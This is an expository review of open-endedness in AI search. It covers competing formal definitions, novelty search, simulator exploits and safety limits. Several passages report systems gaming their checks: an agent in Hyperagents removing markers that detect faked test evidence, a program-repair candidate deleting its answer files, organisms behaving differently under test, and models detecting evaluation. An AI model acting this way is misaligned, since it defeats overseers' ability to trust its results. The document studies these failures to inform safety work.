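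This is novelty search with a learned descriptor, applied to the history of a single world. A pattern that settles or repeats scores poorly because its later pictures resemble earlier ones. The designer doesn't have to specify what kind of creature or pattern to look for, but CLIP determines which visible changes count, and a process that changes without looking different gets no credit. Such a model may also respond strongly to pictures that depict nothing, a risk familiar from the new Picbreeder. Each test simulates a limited number of steps, so a high score shows continuing novelty only over that period.

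### Four definitions of open-endedness

ASAL's score measures open-endedness as continuing novelty. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) quotes a similar definition by Sigaud and colleagues, in which a process is open-ended to an observer if it will always eventually produce something new from that observer's perspective. The definition doesn't specify what counts as new. If the observer compares pictures pixel by pixel, a television showing random noise is open-ended, since almost every frame differs from all earlier ones.

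**Novel and learnable.** Hughes and colleagues try to exclude the noisy television by describing the observer as someone who learns to predict. Let loss(t, T) be the expected error when the observer has seen the first t artifacts, the things a system produces, and predicts number T. A system is open-ended to this observer if it meets two conditions:

- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with loss(t, T′) > loss(t, T).
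- Learnability: for any T and any t < t′ < T, loss(t′, T) < loss(t, T).

For example, a system might produce increasingly complicated mazes. After seeing ten mazes, an observer predicts the 11th with an error of 2 and the 50th with an error of 6, so the mazes are becoming more novel. After 40 mazes, the error for the 50th has dropped to 3, so the observer has learned from the earlier mazes.

Random noise fails the novelty condition because the observer soon learns how often each brightness occurs, and after that no frame is less predictable than another. If someone keeps switching the television to a new, arbitrary kind of noise, the noise stays novel, but it fails the learnability condition because earlier channels don't help to predict later ones. Taken literally, this condition is very strict, because a single uninformative artifact would violate it. Hughes and colleagues apply it more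 loosely to real systems, and count POET as open-ended for a limited time because its new courses are hard to foresee but resemble their parents.

**Useful information.** Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that a system can produce novel and learnable things without getting better at anything. They define open-endedness for bandits, which are problems where an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. The bit-equivalent of a reward level is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to choose actions with that expected reward:

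B(ρ) = the smallest mutual information between θ and A, over all ways of choosing A with expected reward of at least ρ

where θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment and A for the action. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward so that the average bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time.

Most standard bandits fail this test. With eight actions, for example, three bits are enough to name the best one, so the bit-equivalent can never exceed three bits. Even infinitely many actions are not enough if their rewards are independent, because the average bit-equivalent then grows at most logarithmically with time.

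Zhu and Van Roy construct an environment that passes this test. It is in effect an endless row of switches, each of which changes the reward by an unknown amount when turned on. The amounts follow a bell curve with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so only about 16% of the switches help. An agent can always gain more by learning the effects of more switches. If it knew what the first 100 did and turned on only the helpful ones, it would earn about 8.3 on average, and if it knew the first 1,000, it would earn about 83.

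Thompson sampling, a standard method, fails here. It draws plausible values for every unknown and acts as if they were true, so it would try to turn on infinitely many untested switches. An agent limited to a fixed number of switches runs out of things to learn. Zhu and Van Roy prove that an agent succeeds if it gradually extends the part of the row it considers. This is a rare guarantee that learning will not stop, but the definition does not yet cover environments that change with the agent's actions, such as a maze that a robot moves through. The designer also has to supply the sequence of learning targets.

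In *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) look at what a system could build rather than what it has produced. They start with a set of primitives P, such as comparing two distances or checking a result, and a set of operators C for combining them, such as repetition and branching. The closure L(P, C) contains everything the system can make by applying the operators repeatedly. For example, zero and the rule "add one" generate all the natural numbers.

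In one passage, Momennejad and Raileanu define open-endedness as having an infinite closure, meaning that a set of parts can be combined into infinitely many things. They later add that the closure must also be useful and the set of parts as small as possible, since a badly chosen set can generate infinitely many useless things. They criticize POET because its agents reuse whole skills without breaking them into parts that would work in a different kind of world. To address this, they propose training a model to predict the next primitive and operator in a solution. They leave open whether this would take more or less computation than ordinary training.

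The four definitions give different results for random noise and for a fixed maze of 100 regions that robots have already explored completely. The last two definitions concern environments and solvers rather than lists of artifacts, so the examples need slight changes to fit them.

| Definition | Random noise | Finished maze |
|---|---|---|
| Continual novelty | Open-ended if every different frame counts as new | Not open-ended if only a new region counts as new |
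| Novel and learnable | Not open-ended; the noise soon stops becoming less predictable | Not open-ended; the observer can learn all there is to predict |
| Useful information | Not open-ended; no information helps an agent earn more | Not open-ended; at most 6.6 bits name the best region |
| Reusable parts | Not open-ended; endless output is not useful in itself | Depends on the robot, not the maze |

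A robot that has solved a maze by memorizing "left, left, right" has learned nothing it can use in a new maze. A robot that can follow walls, recognize junctions and check where it has been could combine these abilities to solve other mazes. Even if the original maze offers nothing new to either robot, the second may still be capable of open-ended problem solving.

### The observer and the descriptor

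Hughes and colleagues call the choice of observer a very important free parameter. They give the example of a system that designs aircraft, which would be open-ended to an engineering student but not to a mouse or a vastly more knowledgeable alien. The student would find the designs both new and understandable, while the mouse could not learn anything from them and the alien would find nothing new in them.

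The observer's loss function matters just as much, because it determines which errors count. In the finished maze, an observer who predicts only where robots stop has nothing left to learn, while one who predicts their exact routes may keep seeing new behavior for a long time. A descriptor that records only the end position differs in the same way from one that records the whole path. Hughes and colleagues say that the loss function represents what the observer finds interesting. They require the observer to fix it in advance, without knowledge of the system, which prevents anyone from adjusting it until the system passes but still leaves open which loss function to choose.

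The other two formal definitions make this choice elsewhere. Zhu and Van Roy need a reward function to separate useful from useless information, and Momennejad and Raileanu need some way to tell which combinations are useful. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (2016) avoids the need for an observer by comparing a system with an equivalent isolated one. The system's patterns must not repeat within the expected time for the isolated system to return to an earlier state, and some of its behavior must never occur in isolated systems. This test is more objective, but a system could pass it without producing anything people would want.

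For most engineering purposes, Hughes and colleagues recommend human observers because the results are meant to benefit people. That choice is reasonable, but it isn't neutral. Human observers also have limited memory. Someone reading ever harder Wikipedia articles would at first find them new and learnable, but would eventually forget the basics needed to follow the later ones.

### How long the systems have kept producing

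Hughes and colleagues distinguish systems that would remain open-ended forever from those that remain so for a limited time. All the evidence from runs is about the second kind.

| System | Length of run or time to plateau | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original POET | Plateau after about 20,000 iterations | Few new challenges afterward |
| Enhanced POET | 60,000 iterations, about 12 days | Still producing, slightly more slowly |
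| AdA (2023) | Plateau after about one month of training | Novelty began to level off |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | 80 rounds | Better coding agents |
| Picbreeder with AI models (2026) | 2,000 sessions | Many repeats in the standard setting |

Google DeepMind trained an agent, AdA, in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. AdA eventually plateaued, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network. Even a huge number of variations on one kind of world can therefore run out of novelty.

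The lengths in the table are not directly comparable. A POET iteration includes one training step for each agent, while a session on the new Picbreeder covers 20 generations of pictures. The systems from 2025 and 2026 use much more capable models and produce results that people can use or recognize. But 80 rounds are too few to show whether the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements would have continued.

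A stronger test would be to run a system until the novelty of its output clearly levels off, on a measure that the researchers chose beforehand and the search did not use. Repeating the run with the same algorithm in a richer environment would then show whether the environment or the algorithm had set the limit.

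## Setting limits on a search that has no stated goal

A candidate can meet an objective as written without doing what its designer intended, which AI researchers call specification gaming. When Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in 1994 and rewarded their average speed over the ground, the winners were tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Dropping the objective removes this kind of mistake, because a novelty score stops rewarding creatures that fall once enough of them have fallen in the same way. But candidates can still benefit from faults in the simulator, and they can be new without being useful.

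### Faults in the simulator

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them. In one, Sims's swimming creatures twitched small body parts very fast. The simulator calculated motion in short steps, and its accumulated errors shot the creatures through the water. In another, a simulator used longer time steps for soft robots with fewer cells. Robots evolved with so few cells that their undersides sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator moved them along by repeatedly pushing them back out.

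Robert Feldt tried to evolve a brake controller for aircraft landing on a carrier and got nearly perfect scores almost immediately. The controllers applied forces so large that their values overflowed and the simulator recorded zero, which counted as a gentle landing.

These stories don't show how common such faults are, because the editors picked them from 90 submissions. The three searches had objectives, but the faults were in the simulators and would have been there without one. A novelty search would reward such a fault for as long as it led to new behavior. The reward would soon disappear if the fault always had the same result, but if the fault could carry a robot any distance, the search might never run out of new end positions, as happened in the maze without outer walls. In MAP-Elites, a fault that inflates a candidate's quality has a more lasting effect, because working candidates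 cannot replace that candidate in its cell.

Two of the accounts involve MAP-Elites. In one, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it could not open, and expected the arm only to push a box around. The search found movements that struck the box in a way that forced the fingers open, so the arm could grip it. In the other, the team behind the six-legged robot expected the cell for gaits in which no foot touches the ground to stay empty. The search filled it with a gait in which the robot walked upside down on its elbows.

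Neither result depended on a faulty score. MAP-Elites looks for candidates of every kind on the map, including kinds the designer considers impossible. If the researchers had disabled the gripper for safety, the measure would have failed.

### Noise that always looks new

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents with a reward for curiosity. A neural network predicts what the agent will see after its next action, and the agent receives

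reward = (predicted features − observed features)², summed over all features

As the network learns to predict what happens in a place, the reward there falls and the agent moves on. Agents trained only on this reward scored more points than agents that acted at random in about 70% to 75% of 48 Atari games, depending on which features the network predicted. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers arrange games so that players who seek new sights also make progress, which would mean that part of the goal was already in the environment.

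Random events undermine this method because they stay unpredictable however much the agent learns. This is the noisy TV problem, long known as a thought experiment, which Burda and colleagues tested with a simulated television. They first used a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the last one. Agents that received only this reward never found it, while agents that were also curious usually learned to reach it every time. They then added a television to the maze and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents did eventually reach the goal consistently.

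A novelty score has the same weakness if the descriptor includes the noise. Suppose the descriptor is a screen of 100 pixels, each black or white at random, and distance is the number of pixels that differ. Even with 10,000 screens in the archive, a new one would typically differ from its closest neighbor in about 31 pixels, so random screens would never stop scoring as novel. If the descriptor were the robot's end position, the television would not affect the score, but neither would anything useful the robot did along the way.

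*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reviews several remedies. The earliest rewards a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself, so pure noise earns no reward. Another uses only features related to the agent's own actions, but this fails if the agent has a remote control, as it did in the maze. Counting visits to each state worked in small grid worlds but is impractical when almost every state is unique. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) returns to monitoring learning progress, which OMNI also used to choose tasks.

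With novelty search and quality-diversity, you can check more directly by running the candidate again. If its behavior changes every time, the novelty probably came from noise. *Enhancing MAP-Elites with Multiple Parallel Evolution Strategies* (2023) says that finding solutions that perform consistently is a core challenge when evaluations are uncertain.

### Control and creativity

A designer could respond to such problems by restricting the search more tightly, but this might also exclude the discoveries that make it worthwhile. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, call this the tension between control and creativity. They distinguish three levels at which a search can depart from what its designer wants:

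- The **ideal objective** is what the designer hopes to get, including the absence of harm.
- The **explicit incentives** are what the algorithm rewards.
- The **agent incentives** are what the resulting agents pursue, if they can learn.

In an ordinary search, the explicit incentive is close to what the designer wants. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the explicit incentive is a guess about what might eventually lead to something good.

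Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this with biological evolution, treating it as if its ideal objective were beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, not to be intelligent. Humans also developed incentives of their own, such as hunger, which once helped them survive and now contributes to obesity. They can reject evolution's incentive, for example by using birth control, and much of what people value depends on this freedom. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that it may sometimes be desirable for agents to go beyond the incentives that produced them. However, a designer would have no guarantee of approving of what the agents chose instead.

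The paper finds no clear answer in the history of attempts to steer evolution. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia damaged wildlife and didn't solve the problem they were brought in for. The paper offers "few confident recommendations" and mostly proposes experiments.

Hughes and colleagues see less conflict between safety and open-endedness. Under their definition, a system is open-ended for people only if people can keep learning from what it produces, so keeping its products understandable serves both aims. But people might learn to predict a series of dangerous inventions quite well, so meeting the definition does not make a system safe. Hughes and colleagues call it an open problem to direct such a system toward an objective without ending its open-endedness. A system also needs some direction to be useful, since one that explores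 all of mathematics could spend its time on obscure theorems.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that a single safety test is not enough. If R(A) is the estimated harm from product A and ε is the highest acceptable level, then a system can pass with

R(A at time t′) ≤ ε, and later R(A at time t*) > ε

This is a good reason to keep testing, but it does not show that harm will occur. Novelty makes later products harder to predict but not necessarily more dangerous. For example, a program could produce new melodies forever without hurting anyone.

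Sheth and colleagues also claim, without proof, that safety, speed and novelty form an "impossible triangle", in which improving two always worsens the third. Their example is OpenClaw, an AI agent for which users share add-on skills. It reportedly gained over 300,000 users within 60 days, while its registry grew to more than 5,400 skills and an audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows that security lagged behind growth, but it doesn't show that better security would have reduced novelty. The outer walls of the maze are a counterexample, because they kept the robots inside and helped them find the goal. The triangle is more plausible for a search that no longer wastes effort on useless variety.

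Sheth and colleagues also answer critics in the version of their paper published in the proceedings of a 2026 conference. Some critics say that useful cooperation may emerge without outside control. The researchers reply that coordination in controlled settings may not carry over to longer and freer runs. Other critics say that constraints may prove ineffective or too restrictive. The researchers reply that they want early safety analysis, not broad limits on development.

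Other work from 2026 largely agrees that the problem is unsolved. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) considers systems that could extend their own standards of evaluation. It argues that the mechanism making such systems open-ended would also make them hard to constrain, but describes its framework as mainly conceptual. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) concludes that most existing methods provide only partial evidence and control.

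### Limits on what the search tries

Some limits restrict which candidates the program may run or breed from. Others let the search try anything but restrict which results people use. The right choice depends mainly on whether testing a candidate can do harm. A simulated robot that crashes wastes only a little computing time, so the designer can allow the crash and keep the robot as a possible stepping stone. A real robot may break or injure someone, so the designer has to check each candidate before running it.

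| Limit | What it restricts | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraints | Search | Valid candidates may be hard to find | Tested on game content |
| Pass-or-fail criteria | Search | Less variety | Tested in mazes and on house designs |
| Isolation | What a test can affect | Results may not work outside | In regular use |
| Formal checkers | Search and use | Excludes questions that no program can check | Tested in mathematics |
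| Human review | Mainly use | Reviewers' time | In use; little evidence on safety |
| Complexity budgets | Search | Slower change | Proposed |

**Hard constraints** rule out invalid candidates, such as game levels that nobody can finish. Deleting these candidates would also delete stepping stones, so *Intentional Computational Level Design* (2019) keeps them in a second population within each cell of a MAP-Elites map, much as some novelty searches do with candidates that fail a minimal criterion. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) also keeps invalid candidates in a second population, in a novelty search for spaceship designs. Constraints can still be too demanding. In *The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark* (2025), valid content was very hard to find for some games, although one algorithm filled its whole population with valid content in every run for three others.

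Keeping invalid candidates does not help when testing one would do harm. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark for this case, in which a novelty search must discover as many robot behaviors as possible without ever testing one that hits a wall. In another version, MAP-Elites must fill a list of desirable cells without finding good candidates for a list of forbidden ones. Sheth and colleagues suggest exploring only within a fixed distance of behavior known to be safe. These remain proposals, though *Guided Safe Shooting* (2022) addresses a related problem by using MAP-Elites within a reinforcement learning method with safety constraints.

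**Pass-or-fail criteria** can reduce the variety a search finds. *Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI* (2020) used novelty search to design houses for a simulated household. The search found an average of about 181 novel houses with no minimum quality, but only about 62 with a minimum of 0.1 or 0.2. Many of the lost houses were probably poor, since the population's average quality without a minimum was only 0.033.

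Candidates can also evolve to pass a criterion without meeting its purpose. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication. After each mutation, he tested the organism separately and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because organisms evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's inputs. Ofria then made the test inputs match the normal ones, but organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication, so some passed the test by luck. He solved the problem by monitoring replication rates in the normal environment and comparing them with those of earlier generations.

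Similar problems now affect tests of AI models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that models can often detect when someone is testing them, which makes the results less trustworthy.

**Isolation** limits the damage a candidate can do while it runs. Lehman and colleagues describe a program-repair search that compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the faulty test then gave perfect scores to it and the others. Denying candidates write access to the files would have prevented this. But designers can only block the interactions they know about. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip and then disabled the parts of the chip that were not connected to it. The circuit worked less well, apparently because those parts had influenced it electromagnetically.

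A search isolated in a simulator may also find solutions that fail in reality. Ecoffet and colleagues propose using two simulators, a rough one for the search and a more accurate one for checking the results. The second simulator might well have exposed the vibrating soft robots, whose movement depended on long time steps, but it would miss any fault it shares with the first.

**Formal checkers** confine the search to questions whose answers a program can verify. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that a reliable checker gives strong grounds for accepting a result but restricts research to fields that have one. An unreliable checker has the same faults as any score. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve sometimes found loopholes when a checker tested a condition at selected values instead of all values. For example, a checker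 that tried only whole numbers would wrongly accept (x − 0.3)(x − 0.6) as always positive, because the expression is positive at every whole number but negative at 0.45.

*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) adds that even when AlphaEvolve runs with a fixed checker, mathematicians must still ensure that the score reflects the intended problem and prove any general theorem the examples suggest.

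### Limits on what people use

Human review is more practical for the finished collection than for everything the search tries. At ten seconds each, watching the 13,000 gaits in the six-legged robot's map would take 36 hours, while watching all 40 million simulated trials would take more than 12 years. Reviewing the results afterward also preserves surprises that a rule might exclude. A ban on gaits without foot contact would have removed the elbow walker before anyone could decide whether it was useful.

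Reviewers can miss faults that don't show in a short demonstration. Sheth and colleagues propose several layers of review, in which inexpensive monitors check everything and pass suspicious cases to more capable reviewers. They also suggest complexity budgets, which would limit how much each product may differ from earlier ones so that people can keep up. A low budget could rule out large but harmless jumps and still allow a long series of small changes to end somewhere dangerous. Human guidance during the search made novelty search more efficient in earlier experiments, and Ecoffet and colleagues recommend testing whether it also makes the products safer.

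Self-modifying agents need stricter rules because the search can change the programs that carry out its later steps. *Darwin Gödel Machine* lets agents alter their own code but leaves letting them alter the rules of the search to future work. *Hyperagents* (2026) tested a related system in a sandbox, where agents had no access to the final test tasks. The researchers logged all tool calls and code changes, published the logs and kept people in charge throughout. The paper acknowledges that hiding the final tasks does not stop agents from gaming the score used during the search, as an agent did when it removed the markers used to detect faked test evidence. It also warns that systems may come to change faster than people can audit them.

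Automated reviewers could keep pace, but they would need checking too. If a reviewer learns alongside the system, both may come to make the same mistakes. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* leaves open how independent the judge must be from the system that generates candidates. A cautious designer can keep one set of tests fixed during each run and out of the search's reach, and have people update it between runs.
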